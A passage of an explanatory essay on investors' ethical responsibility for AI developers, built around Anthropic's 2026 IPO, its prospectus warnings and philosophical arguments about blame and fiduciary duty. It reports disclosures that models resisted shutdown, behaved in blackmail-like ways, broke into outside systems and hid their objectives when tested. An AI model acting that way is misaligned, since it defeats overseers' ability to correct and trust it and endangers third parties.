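# The ethical responsibility of investors in companies building transformative AI

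## Who pays for advanced AI, and what it means to hold an investor responsible

Developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, and they pay for much of that work with investors' money. Several developers hope to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and some of their leaders say the result could be a catastrophe. The investors range from governments' investment funds to ordinary savers. People disagree about whether investors share moral responsibility for what developers do, and if so, how much and for what.

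The best-documented case is from November 2026, when Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, first sold shares to the general public in an initial public offering (IPO). Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. The base sale of 980 million shares came to $81.3 billion. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz reported in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that buyers had asked for nearly seven times the shares available. SpaceX, the rocket company that now includes the AI developer xAI, had set the previous record in June, when it raised $75 billion.

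At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting existing shares, and about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which adds shares people could still claim through options and convertible notes. Both figures come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The price then fell below $83 within a week, but reached a record $122.18 on December 3, which put the company's market value at roughly $1.63 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

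In its prospectus, the legal document that describes a share offering and its risks, Anthropic told these buyers that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In the full sentence, which Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reprinted, Anthropic attributed the concern to people inside and outside the company and tied it to AI built or run without adequate safeguards. Some press accounts omitted these qualifications. For example, The Week's *Anthropic* (2026), summarising a newspaper column, stated that the technology poses such risks.

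Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The length is weak evidence of how dangerous Anthropic thinks its products are. Companies going public commonly publish long lists of risks, as the IPO scholar Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They also have a legal motive to be exhaustive, since shareholders who lose money may sue over an omitted risk. Some of the content is harder to attribute to legal caution, such as Anthropic's disclosure that its own models had tried to resist shutdown in tests and had behaved in ways resembling blackmail. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders said the company was founded in large part to help the world avoid such dangers.

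US law requires this warning to protect the people who buy the shares. They can read it, decide whether the risk is worth taking, and pay less if they are worried. Most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe have bought nothing, and as Direct Message News observed, nobody asked them. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. Because of it, the sale raises ethical questions as well as financial ones, including whether someone who reads the warning and buys anyway is partly responsible if the harm comes, and whether buying creates obligations before then.

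### What an investor buys

A share is a part of the ownership of a company. It entitles the holder to a part of any profits the company pays out and, if the company closes, a part of whatever is left after it pays its debts. The holder can also sell the share, which is how most investors hope to make money. Shares usually carry votes, though at Anthropic the votes of special shares held by the co-founders and a trust outweigh the public's.

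A company receives investors' money when it sells them new shares in the primary market. It receives nothing when investors trade existing shares among themselves in the secondary market.

Anthropic's IPO included both new shares and existing ones. The banks running the sale used an option to buy 147 million extra shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion before fees. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that for the new shares (Anthropic, 2026), and its co-founders received the remaining $2 billion or so for 23.6 million shares of their own. Alongside the IPO, seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of new shares directly from Anthropic in a private placement.

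Almost every purchase since has taken place in the secondary market. On November 24 alone, investors traded about 311.5 million Anthropic shares, according to figures in *ANT Falls Below Its $83 IPO Price in Its Fourth Session* (Ali, 2026). At that day's prices, those shares were worth around $25 billion, nearly as much as the whole private placement, and none of the money went to Anthropic. Active trading in its shares may still help a company indirectly, for instance by letting it sell new shares later at a better price. People dispute how much this helps.

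Shareholders also have limited liability, which means they can lose only what they paid for their shares. Someone who bought 100 Anthropic shares at the offer price can lose at most $8,300, even if a court orders Anthropic to pay damages larger than everything it owns. Victims and lenders can claim the company's assets but, outside rare cases such as fraud, not the shareholders' houses and savings.

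Limited liability encourages people to invest in ventures they do not run, and large companies could hardly raise capital without it. But it limits shareholders' losses without limiting their gains, and when a company does more damage than it can pay for, the victims bear the rest. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal, but that sum would cover little of a harm on the scale the prospectus describes.

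### Who the investors are

"Investor" covers people and institutions with very little in common. The main kinds, with an example of each:

- Founding backers put money in when a company is little more than a plan. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.
- Venture firms pool money from wealthy people and institutions and buy stakes in young companies. Menlo Ventures has put about $1 billion into Anthropic since 2023, and its stake had grown to more than $14 billion before the IPO, by the tally in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*.
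- Some technology companies invest in a developer and also sell it computing power. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and owns 14.6% of it, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, reported. Anthropic in turn has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, about six times what Amazon put in, whether or not it uses the capacity.
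- Sovereign funds invest on behalf of a state. Singapore's GIC has put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic.
- Pension funds and index funds invest the savings of millions of people who mostly never choose individual companies. An index fund buys whatever is on a published list. The Invesco QQQ Trust follows the Nasdaq-100, so it will have to buy Anthropic shares if the company joins that list, which could happen as soon as December 21.
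- Philanthropic foundations hold shares to pay for charitable work. The OpenAI Foundation is an odd example, because it got its stake through OpenAI's origins as a nonprofit and did not buy in as an outsider would. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) put the stake at more than $180 billion in February.
- Small savers buy on their own account. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its IPO shares for them, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*.
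- Employees receive shares as part of their pay. The IPO made most of Anthropic's 5,300 employees millionaires at least, by the account in The Week. They put in work where others put in cash, and they are the only group on this list who build the models.

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft make it harder to say who is investing in AI, because they develop it inside much larger businesses. Someone who buys Alphabet shares for Google's search advertising also acquires a small part of its Gemini models and of Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic. Anyone who holds a broad fund of US shares already owns some of both, probably without having thought about it.

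OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has not yet sold shares to the public, so its money comes from private rounds. At the end of March it completed a $122 billion round that valued it at $852 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that Amazon had agreed to supply $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank $30 billion each. Of Amazon's share, $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Amazon is also a leading backer of Anthropic, so it is hardly choosing one developer's values over the other's. Verdict reported that individuals invested about $3 billion through banks.

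OpenAI's latest round has gone less smoothly. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since reduced its target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and the round was still open on December 1, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which drew on Financial Times reporting. OpenAI had raised about $15 billion by mid-November, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. The reluctance that the Financial Times described concerned OpenAI's losses and price, not safety. OpenAI now plans its own IPO for the first half of 2027.

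### Four senses of "responsible"

Arguments about investors are often confused because "responsible" has several meanings, which an example can help separate. Suppose a developer releases a model with weak safeguards, and a criminal group uses it to make a biological weapon that kills people. One of the developer's shareholders is a technology company that paid billions for new shares and supplied the chips. Another is a nurse who bought ten shares from a stranger on the stock exchange.

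Someone is causally responsible for an outcome if they contributed to it. The technology company's money and chips went into the model, though the developer might have found both elsewhere. The nurse's money went to the stranger, so any link between her purchase and the deaths is weak and indirect. Calling someone a cause does not amount to criticising them, because a person can contribute to a disaster that nobody could have foreseen.

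Moral responsibility, in the sense of blame, requires more than that. On most accounts, a person deserves blame only if they did something wrong, had some control over it, and knew or should have known what they were doing. An investor who received the warning in the prospectus cannot easily plead ignorance. Blame also comes in degrees, and on almost any view the criminals and the developer would deserve most of it. If the investors deserve any, it would be for complicity, which is blameworthy involvement in a wrong that someone else commits.

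People can deserve blame for creating a risk, even if no harm results. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still done something wrong. The catastrophe described in Anthropic's prospectus has not happened and may never happen, so any blame that investors deserve for it today is for helping to expose other people to the danger.

Someone is legally responsible if a court can punish them or make them pay. Limited liability protects the nurse from this, and it protects the technology company as a shareholder, though victims might try to sue the company as a supplier. Hardly anyone in this debate claims that buying a developer's shares makes a person legally liable for what its models do. The legal dispute that matters is about fiduciary duty, the duty of someone who manages other people's money to act loyally and prudently for them. Lawyers disagree about how far that duty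 lets a pension fund turn down a profitable share on moral grounds.

Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to act from now on, whether or not the investor has done anything wrong. It might mean questioning the company's directors, voting, selling the shares or giving the profits away. If the nurse had inherited her ten shares, nobody could blame her for buying them, but she might still have a duty to use her vote.

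The argument over AI investors is therefore mostly about causes, blame and duties to act, and answering one of these questions does not answer the others. If the nurse's purchase made no difference to the developer, that is a strong reason to think she was not a cause. But it clears her of blame only if blame requires making a difference, which many philosophers deny.

Four positions have formed around these questions:

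- Some people hold that the possible harm is so great, and falls on so many who never agreed to it, that investing in a developer is a moral choice which the investor must be able to defend.
- Others think investors have done their part if they obey the law and serve their clients faithfully, and that governments and the companies' own directors should deal with the danger.
- A third group ties responsibility to involvement and to leverage, meaning an investor's ability to change a company's conduct, so that Amazon might owe a great deal and a saver in an index fund next to nothing.
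- Others again see investment as a way to make AI safer, whether by funding a more careful developer, by pressing for caution as a shareholder, or by earning money to spend on safety.

People who disagree about investors' responsibility differ on two factual questions and two that are harder to classify. The factual questions are whether an investor's money changes what a developer does and how much say shareholders have. The other two are whether someone who changes nothing can still be responsible and how well an outsider can judge which developers deserve trust.

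## The case that the stakes make investing in AI developers a moral choice

Some people think that anyone who buys shares in an AI developer should be able to defend the purchase to those it might endanger. Not all of them think that investing is wrong. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI could do vast and irreversible harm, up to the death of everyone.
2. Most of the people who would suffer have never agreed to the risk.
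3. Developers need a great deal of capital to build such systems, and investors supply it.
4. Investors know about the danger, because developers have warned them.
5. Someone who knowingly helps to put others in grave danger without their consent owes them a justification, and "I expected to make money" is not enough.
6. So the choice to invest in a developer needs a moral justification as well as a financial one.

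Most people already accept that we owe an explanation to those we endanger. Suppose someone lends money to a neighbour who plans to store explosives in the basement of a block of flats. The other residents would expect an explanation from the lender as well as from the neighbour, even if the loan was legal and paid good interest. The lender might have a good one, for instance that the neighbour needs the explosives to clear a landslide that threatens the building. People who invest in AI for the sake of safety offer roughly this kind of explanation, and the argument does not rule it out.

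The claim about consent is true as a description, but people routinely endanger each other without asking, as drivers do with pedestrians. A defender of the argument can answer that drivers and pedestrians are mostly the same people, that elected governments make the rules of the road, and that a crash kills a limited number of people. Buyers of Anthropic's shares cannot claim official permission either. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has approved or disapproved of the shares.

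*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), suggests a way to narrow the gap between those who take the risk and those who bear it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) If people and governments around the world could buy shares in the developers, more of them would get some of the profits and some influence. Bostrom compares this with a US government project, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1. The coefficient is about 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership and would be about 0.96 for a project in which only Americans had a stake. Both distributions are very unequal, and Bostrom grants that people in poor countries would have very little influence. Owning a share is also not the same as consenting to the risk. In the online discussion of the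 paper, one reader claimed to stand with a majority of humanity who "do not consent to the risks", and giving them shares would not obviously change that.

It is not obvious that developers need more of investors' money. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by the end of June Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still had about $131.7 billion of it. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, far more than it has. Anthropic has therefore spent little of its investors' cash, but it could hardly have made commitments that large without their backing.

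### The lopsided payoff

Limited liability caps a shareholder's losses at what they paid for the shares. Extinction makes the payoff even more lopsided, because nobody can make or lose money after it.

Suppose someone is choosing between an Anthropic share and a government bond that costs the same, and the chance that AI kills everyone is p. If humanity survives, the share pays S and the bond pays B. The expected advantage of the share is then

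(1 − p) × (S − B).

As long as p is below 1, this is positive whenever S is greater than B, so a buyer who cares only about money makes the same choice whether p is 1% or 50%. (A high p might persuade someone to spend their savings now, but it isn't a reason to prefer the bond.) Mowshowitz makes much the same point about Anthropic's own debt, saying that the company might kill everyone, but that the stock and the bond would then "perform identically". A high share price is therefore poor evidence that investors think AI is safe.

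Investors would die in such a catastrophe too, which gives them a selfish but weak reason to be careful. If buying a share makes extinction slightly more likely, the buyer bears about one eight-billionth of the extra danger but keeps all the profit on the share.

After a smaller catastrophe, markets and courts would still be working, so the developer's share price would fall and victims could sue. Companies usually insure against such claims, which helps ensure that victims get paid. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. It adds that it may be unable to buy some kinds of cover at all, leaving it with "potentially significant uninsured losses" (reprinted in the National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

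OpenAI has had similar trouble. In late 2025, it had only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks and was considering paying claims with investors' money, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which drew on Financial Times reporting.

Investors rushing to buy a risk that insurers refuse have different incentives. An insurer earns a fixed premium however well the company does, so it has to worry mainly about the worst cases, while a shareholder can make many times the original stake and has every reason to focus on the best ones. Insurers' reluctance may also fade with experience. According to the National Law Review, they first excluded many losses from cyberattacks and later built a separate market to cover them.

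The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a legal remedy, which a participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper brought up. A developer whose AI caused certain kinds of harm would owe damages of

D = (M + H) × F^N,

where H is the harm to the victims, M is an extra amount above zero, and F is a multiplier greater than one. N counts how many of eight aggravating conditions contributed, such as the AI improving itself, deceiving people on purpose or resisting its owners' control. If F were 2 and four conditions applied, the developer would owe 16 times the sum of M and H. Shareholders would then have a strong financial reason to fear a near miss. The rule could not compensate anyone after an extinction, though, and the participant thought that developers might have to carry insurance for such large sums, which insurers may be unable to provide.

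### What Anthropic told its buyers

Anthropic's investors would find it hard to claim they didn't know the risks. The company's warnings go well beyond the sentence about existential risk, and some describe things that have already happened.

Anthropic warns that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). AI agents working for hours or days could delete data or complete financial transactions before anyone could stop them. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reported that four of Anthropic's models had already broken into other organisations' systems. One gained administrator access, changed settings and read someone's private information. Anthropic also warns that people could use its models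 to help make chemical and biological weapons, and that its safeguards against this might fail.

Anthropic also warns that it may not notice when something is wrong with its models. They write much of its code and do a growing part of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model (one with aims its makers did not intend) could undermine the work meant to catch it. The models have also become better at hiding their objectives, and Anthropic says its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". In a draft of the prospectus, Anthropic called models' awareness of being tested "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic also acknowledged AI could advance faster than the company can evaluate and safeguard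 new models.

Buyers had heard similar warnings elsewhere. In September an Anthropic researcher quit, warning that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. In *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), Semafor responded with a spoof list of risk factors for the coming IPOs. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that on the day trading began, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of AI's "very real risks" before ringing the opening bell.

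Amodei has also put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. In the remarks covered by Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that outcome included social destabilisation and severe misuse as well as threats to human existence, so extinction alone would have to be less likely. People often misreport his numbers, as Nolan does in describing them as a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

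Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Management, told the Associated Press that disclosure lets people decide whether they want to help finance a company. If so, anyone who read the warnings and bought shares in Anthropic's IPO made an informed decision to help finance it. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous systems, even though it admits that safety might not keep up.

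A warning like this can prove only so much about a buyer. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as routine. Many of the warnings also end with the harm to Anthropic's reputation, finances or legal position, so a hurried reader could think the main danger was to the share price. The warnings also include little about how Anthropic would use the buyers' money. Hindustan Times found no figure for safety spending in the draft, although Anthropic had said separately that safety took about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July.

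Someone who owns Anthropic through a fund has probably never seen the prospectus. They could have learned of the danger from the news, but it is harder to say they chose to finance it.

### A pro rata calculation

An invented example shows how large an investor's part in a catastrophe could look. Someone who bought 980 shares in Anthropic's IPO paid about $81,300, a millionth of the $81.3 billion that the base sale raised. Suppose the $81.3 billion adds one percentage point to the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive. That adds 80 million expected deaths (the number who would die multiplied by the added chance). If we divide these deaths among the buyers in proportion to what they paid, the buyer of 980 shares is responsible for 80, and a buyer of 100 shares for about eight.

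Nobody has measured the one percentage point, and the result is proportional to it. If the money adds a hundredth of a point, the larger buyer's share is 0.8 of a death.

The division also rests on the doubtful assumptions that every dollar added the same risk and that every dollar went to Anthropic. If Anthropic could have done everything it planned with $60 billion, the last $21 billion added no risk. NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026) put the amount that went to the company at about $79.4 billion, so roughly $1,900 of our buyer's money went to existing shareholders and did not fund AI development.

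Pro rata attribution also assigns all the deaths to the buyers and none to the executives who decide what to build or the engineers who build it. If half were assigned to executives and engineers, this buyer's figure would fall to 40. But one person's responsibility may not shrink because another's grows. The method also ignores what would have happened if this buyer had not invested, even though other investors wanted the same shares. The figure of 80 is therefore an average and doesn't measure how many people would be safer if one buyer had not invested.

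### Wei Dai's refusal

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, Dai recalled that the round valued Anthropic at $1 billion. Moran reported that after its stock market debut Anthropic was worth around $2 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which is about 2,000 times as much. An early investor's stake would have grown by less than that, because Anthropic has issued many new shares since the first round.

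One of Dai's reasons for refusing was to avoid contributing to existential risk. Another was to avoid signalling that starting another AI developer was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. Dai believed that Anthropic had invited people from the communities most worried about AI partly to gain their implicit endorsement. Dai considered a kinder explanation, that Anthropic wanted such people to hold it to account, but recalled that a manager would have voted on the investors' behalf. Dai did not know this person to be very concerned about AI risk. In a later exchange, Dai added that another important reason was to avoid becoming biased in Anthropic's favour.

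The only evidence for these motives is Dai's own account. When someone asked for proof that Dai had not invented them afterwards, the earliest public mention Dai could point to was from 2023, two years after the round. Dai expressed no regret about the decision when asked about the good the profits could have done, and said it was hard to find people who could be trusted to spend money on AI safety without making things worse.

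One commenter thought the refusal unnecessary. Dai could have invested and then said publicly that this was no endorsement, and the sum was trivial next to Anthropic's other funding. Another commenter disagreed, for four reasons:

- Plenty of investors want to back Anthropic now, but early ones made a much bigger difference.
- Most of Anthropic's early staff joined because people concerned about safety seemed to endorse it. A large part of its value rests on that endorsement, and more investment from such people would have strengthened it.
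- Investors cannot freely criticise a company they back. Those who do may find themselves shut out of later rounds, and there is usually an unspoken request to say nothing bad.
- Owning a stake tempts the owner. Criticising the company or supporting regulation that would reduce its value becomes very expensive, and the company's friends have more chances to apply pressure.

This commenter still thought at least one Anthropic investor had plausibly made the right choice by working to counteract these problems. The commenter gave no data for any of the four reasons, and the claim about early staff is the hardest to assess from outside. Jaan Tallinn, who made the opposite choice and led the round, believes Anthropic would have raised the money without him, but accepts that sympathetic investors may have helped it recruit.

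The objections apply much less to someone who buys shares on the Nasdaq today. Hardly anyone will take an anonymous purchase as an endorsement, and a small shareholder can criticize the company freely without being left out of a funding round. The exception is the objection that owning shares biases the investor. One commenter on *Most Anthropic equity that will ever be used for longtermist…*, an online post about charitable money held in Anthropic shares, thought that buying public AI stocks had little effect on the world and worried more about its effect on the buyer. The commenter wrote that owning them "gives you reason to root for an AI boom" and to play down the risk. This temptation presumably grows with the share of someone's wealth at stake, so it would be slight for a saver whose pension fund holds a little Anthropic stock and strong for a founding backer whose fortune depends on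 it.

Dai also objected to Bostrom's proposal itself, arguing that it would help legitimise huge rewards for founders and early investors who, in Dai's view, had made the world less safe. According to *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, a summary of the debate, Bostrom replied that it might be wrong to take money retroactively from people who had acted on the incentives of the existing system, and that moral praise and condemnation would be better tools. Bostrom was defending investors' property, but in doing so he treated investing in AI as something that people can properly praise or blame.

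### Benefits, delay and small probabilities

The arithmetic so far includes only the harm. Anthropic writes in its prospectus that if people direct powerful AI at humanity's hardest problems and manage the risks responsibly, "the potential is extraordinary". Amodei put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25% and the chance of a very good one at 75%.

The same calculation should include these benefits. If the $81.3 billion also brought forward by one year medical advances that would prevent 10 million deaths a year, the buyer of 980 shares would get credit for saving 10 lives, against the 80 expected deaths. If it brought the advances forward by ten years, the credit would be 100 lives, which is more than the expected deaths. These numbers are as invented as the earlier ones, but they show that someone who simply adds up lives could not reject the purchase just because it increased the risk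 of extinction, even if the increase were real.

However, delay would postpone a cure, while extinction would prevent every later cure and every later generation. The 80 million expected deaths include only people alive now, so counting future people greatly strengthens the case for caution.

In a September essay, Amodei argued for delay, writing that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reached critical levels "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". On the invented figures, a two-year delay would lead to 20 million deaths, but it would be justified if it cut the chance of extinction by just a quarter of a percentage point. However, nobody can bring about such a delay by investing in Anthropic or by refusing to. Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down, and Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

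A harder problem is that investment might reduce the danger. If Anthropic is more careful than the competitors it beats, its $81.3 billion could lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and by the same arithmetic our buyer's share would be 80 lives saved. Someone who thought the good and bad effects equally likely would estimate a net effect of zero.

This uncertainty weakens the accusation that investors cause deaths more than it weakens the demand that they justify themselves. The residents of the block of flats would not be reassured to learn that the lender had no idea whether the explosives would save the building or destroy it. An investor who believes that a developer makes the world safer can offer that as a justification, and the question is then whether the belief is reasonable.

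It is also strange to base decisions on such tiny probabilities. In the example, one buyer raises the chance of extinction by one in 100 million. People ignore odds like that every day, and they would be easy to exploit if they did not. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary thief who has no weapon but threatens a disaster so enormous that even a minute chance of it seems worth paying to avoid.

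Defenders of the argument can reply that the thief's threat is improbable because there is no evidence for it, while the buyer's number is small because the example divides a much larger risk among a million equal purchases. That distinction is fair, but the estimates of 10% or 25% are for AI as a whole. The buyer needs to know how much Anthropic's extra money adds to the danger, and there is very little evidence about that.

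If the argument works, it also applies to many people who have never bought a share. Customers provided all of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which Moran puts at $33.2 billion. A business that pays for Claude sends money directly to Anthropic, while someone who buys shares on the Nasdaq does not. Supporters can accept this and say that customers owe the public a justification too. Customers do have one advantage over shareholders in judging the danger clearly, because they can want Anthropic to slow down without wanting something that might reduce their savings.

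## The case that market norms and fiduciary duty are enough

Many investors would say that investing in AI companies needs no special justification, because an investor who obeys the law and serves any clients honestly has met their moral obligations. Elected governments decide which risks companies may impose on the public, and companies compete within those limits. Investors price the remaining risks, so a company that might face ruinous lawsuits pays more for capital. They would add that anyone who thinks AI development is too dangerous should take the matter to a legislature rather than the stock market, because citizens have equal votes in elections while the rich hold most shareholder votes.

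The classic source is *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), a newspaper essay in which the economist Milton Friedman criticizes corporate executives who claim a "social conscience". Friedman argued that an executive works for the shareholders and should run the business as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". If the executive spends more on cutting pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify, the extra money comes from shareholders through lower profits, customers through higher prices or employees through lower wages. The executive has in effect taxed these people and decided how to spend the proceeds, and Friedman thought only a political process could give anyone the right to do that.

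Friedman applied the same reasoning to shareholders. Activists had recently campaigned at General Motors, and he saw most such campaigns as attempts by some shareholders to make others pay for causes those others had not chosen. If a majority of votes at Alphabet favored delaying a new Gemini model for a year, the minority would lose money on a policy they had opposed, and the majority would have no mandate from the public either.

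The argument is stronger when a manager invests on behalf of millions of savers. Some of them will think that AI development should stop, others that people will die if it is delayed, and many will have no opinion. A manager who sold Anthropic shares on moral grounds, or bought more to support its safety work, would impose one of these views on everybody. Keeping the shares for profit does not please everyone, but all the savers signed up for a good return.

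Friedman also doubted that executives would know how to do good. An executive can run a company well without being an expert on inflation, for example, or knowing how much shareholders should sacrifice to reduce it. Likewise, a fund manager who can read a balance sheet probably cannot tell whether a model is deceiving its testers, and even Anthropic says this is getting harder to detect.

Investors' lack of technical expertise is a good reason for them to hesitate before directing a developer's research, but a weaker reason for them to fund it without asking questions. Someone who cannot tell whether a dam will hold should not redesign it, but that is hardly an argument for helping to pay for it. Funds also seek expert advice when their own money is at stake, such as by consulting geologists before buying into a mine.

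### What investors price and what they leave to the law

After the September warnings from Anthropic's staff, Peck (2026) asked several market professionals whether investors cared, for the Axios article *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*. "No," said Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, adding that whether a company might end civilisation does not necessarily come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said attention was on the developers' revenue. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, worried far more about operational and security failures than about the end of humanity. He gave the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update.

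Peck also reported a reason the danger might attract investors. If AI is powerful enough to threaten everyone, companies and governments that could once choose whether to buy it will have to buy it to defend themselves.

A few interviews cannot establish what most investors think, and another interviewee, the investor Paul Kedrosky, said investors were "all over the map". But the analysts' indifference makes financial sense, because no one could spend money after human extinction. Share prices can therefore reflect the chance of another failure like CrowdStrike's while leaving out the risk of extinction almost entirely.

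Financial advice has the same gap. Bernard and Lieber's *What to consider before investing in Anthropic* mentions the company's warning of existential risks, then recommends a diversified mix of stocks and bonds. Diversifying is sensible for someone worried that Anthropic's share price might collapse, but it doesn't protect anyone against extinction.

The market argument therefore relies on the law to address harms that prices leave out. Friedman treated pollution control as a proper aim of government. He answered the objection that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics by saying that people who raise it have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and want to get their way undemocratically.

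That is a strong answer when voters have considered a rule and rejected it. It is weaker when a technology changes faster than legislatures can study it, and Anthropic has acknowledged that AI may advance faster than the company can evaluate new models. Lawmakers also tend to learn from accidents, as they did with aircraft, but they could not learn from an extinction. A majority of Americans also cannot consent on behalf of people in Kenya or India, who would be in just as much danger from an American developer's mistake.

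Someone on Friedman's side could reply that the remedy for bad law is better law, and that investors would make poor substitutes for legislators. That reply works against a shareholder who wants to force a policy on a company, but not against a person who declines to buy shares, because that person taxes nobody and makes no rule for anyone else.

Friedman's limits also include ethical custom, which he mentions but does not explain. Most societies have customs against recklessly risking strangers' lives. If those customs count, a developer could obey the law and still break Friedman's rule.

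### Hart and Zingales on what shareholders want

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Hart and Zingales (2017) accept that a company should serve its shareholders, but deny that this always means making as much money as possible. Shareholders are ordinary people, or institutions investing for them, and many of these people pay extra for electric cars or free-range chicken. If they will give up some money to avoid harming others when they shop, they may want their companies to do the same.

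Friedman would reply that companies should make money and let shareholders give it to good causes. Hart and Zingales think this works only when somebody can undo the harm separately at a reasonable cost. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings. Shareholders could donate their profits to gun control, but it may be more efficient not to sell the magazines. This objection is even stronger for AI because, although shareholders can fund safety research before a catastrophe, no donation can reverse an extinction.

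They express the choice in a simple model. A company can choose a dirty policy or a clean one that makes less profit but does no harm. Let π_D and π_C be the profits from the dirty and clean policies, d the harm of the dirty one in money, and λ the weight that a shareholder gives to harm suffered by other people. A λ of 0 means total indifference, and a λ of 1 means that a dollar of harm to a stranger matters as much as a dollar of profit. The shareholder votes for the clean policy if

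λ > (π_D − π_C) / d.

Suppose the dirty policy makes $150 and causes $60 of pollution, while the clean one makes $100 and causes none. The clean policy gives up $50 of profit to prevent $60 of harm, so a shareholder will vote for it only if λ is above five-sixths. The size of the shareholding doesn't matter, because the model assigns each shareholder the same fraction of the harm as of the profit. It also assumes that people vote as if their own vote will decide the result.

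An invented example suggests how the model would apply to AI. Suppose stricter safeguards would cost a developer $10 billion in profit and reduce the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that prevents 800,000 expected deaths. Even at $1 million per life, the expected harm avoided is $800 billion, so a shareholder should vote for the safeguards if λ is above 10/800, or 1.25%. A λ below that would mean almost complete indifference to strangers.

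However, shareholders would probably disagree more about the hundredth of a percentage point than about the value of strangers' lives. Even a kind shareholder will vote against the safeguards if they think the safeguards are useless. Others may fear that a slower company would lose its customers to a more reckless rival. Hart and Zingales discuss a similar case with two competing companies and leave open whether it is acceptable to do something bad because others would do it anyway.

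Hart and Zingales suggest using polls and votes to find out what shareholders want when they disagree. There is a little evidence that many would favour caution. JUST Capital, a nonprofit that surveys opinion about business, found so much concern about AI guardrails and social upheaval that its chief executive, Martin Whittaker, told Semafor he thought investors were "giving business leaders permission to focus on safety and social stability" (*Investors vs. the public*, 2025). But it is easier to tell a pollster that you like safety than to vote to give up profits. Hart and Zingales also concede that if shareholders' social preferences differ enough, maximising market value may be the best workable rule.

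Hart and Zingales also explain how a company could end up behaving worse than most of its shareholders would like, a result they call "amoral drift". Suppose a clean company is worth $100 a share and would be worth $150 if it turned dirty. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 and announces that anyone who doesn't sell will get less if the bid succeeds. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision will not settle the outcome, so even those who would have voted against the dirty policy sell. Nobody can profit by buying a dirty company and cleaning it up, because they would pay $150 a share and end up with shares worth $100.

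US law now makes such bids difficult, and Anthropic's special voting shares would be another obstacle. But the drift can continue without a bidder if the people who run companies and funds believe they have a legal duty to maximise financial value. Hart and Zingales think this belief is mistaken in general. It is closer to the truth for pension funds.

### Loyalty, prudence and whose interests count

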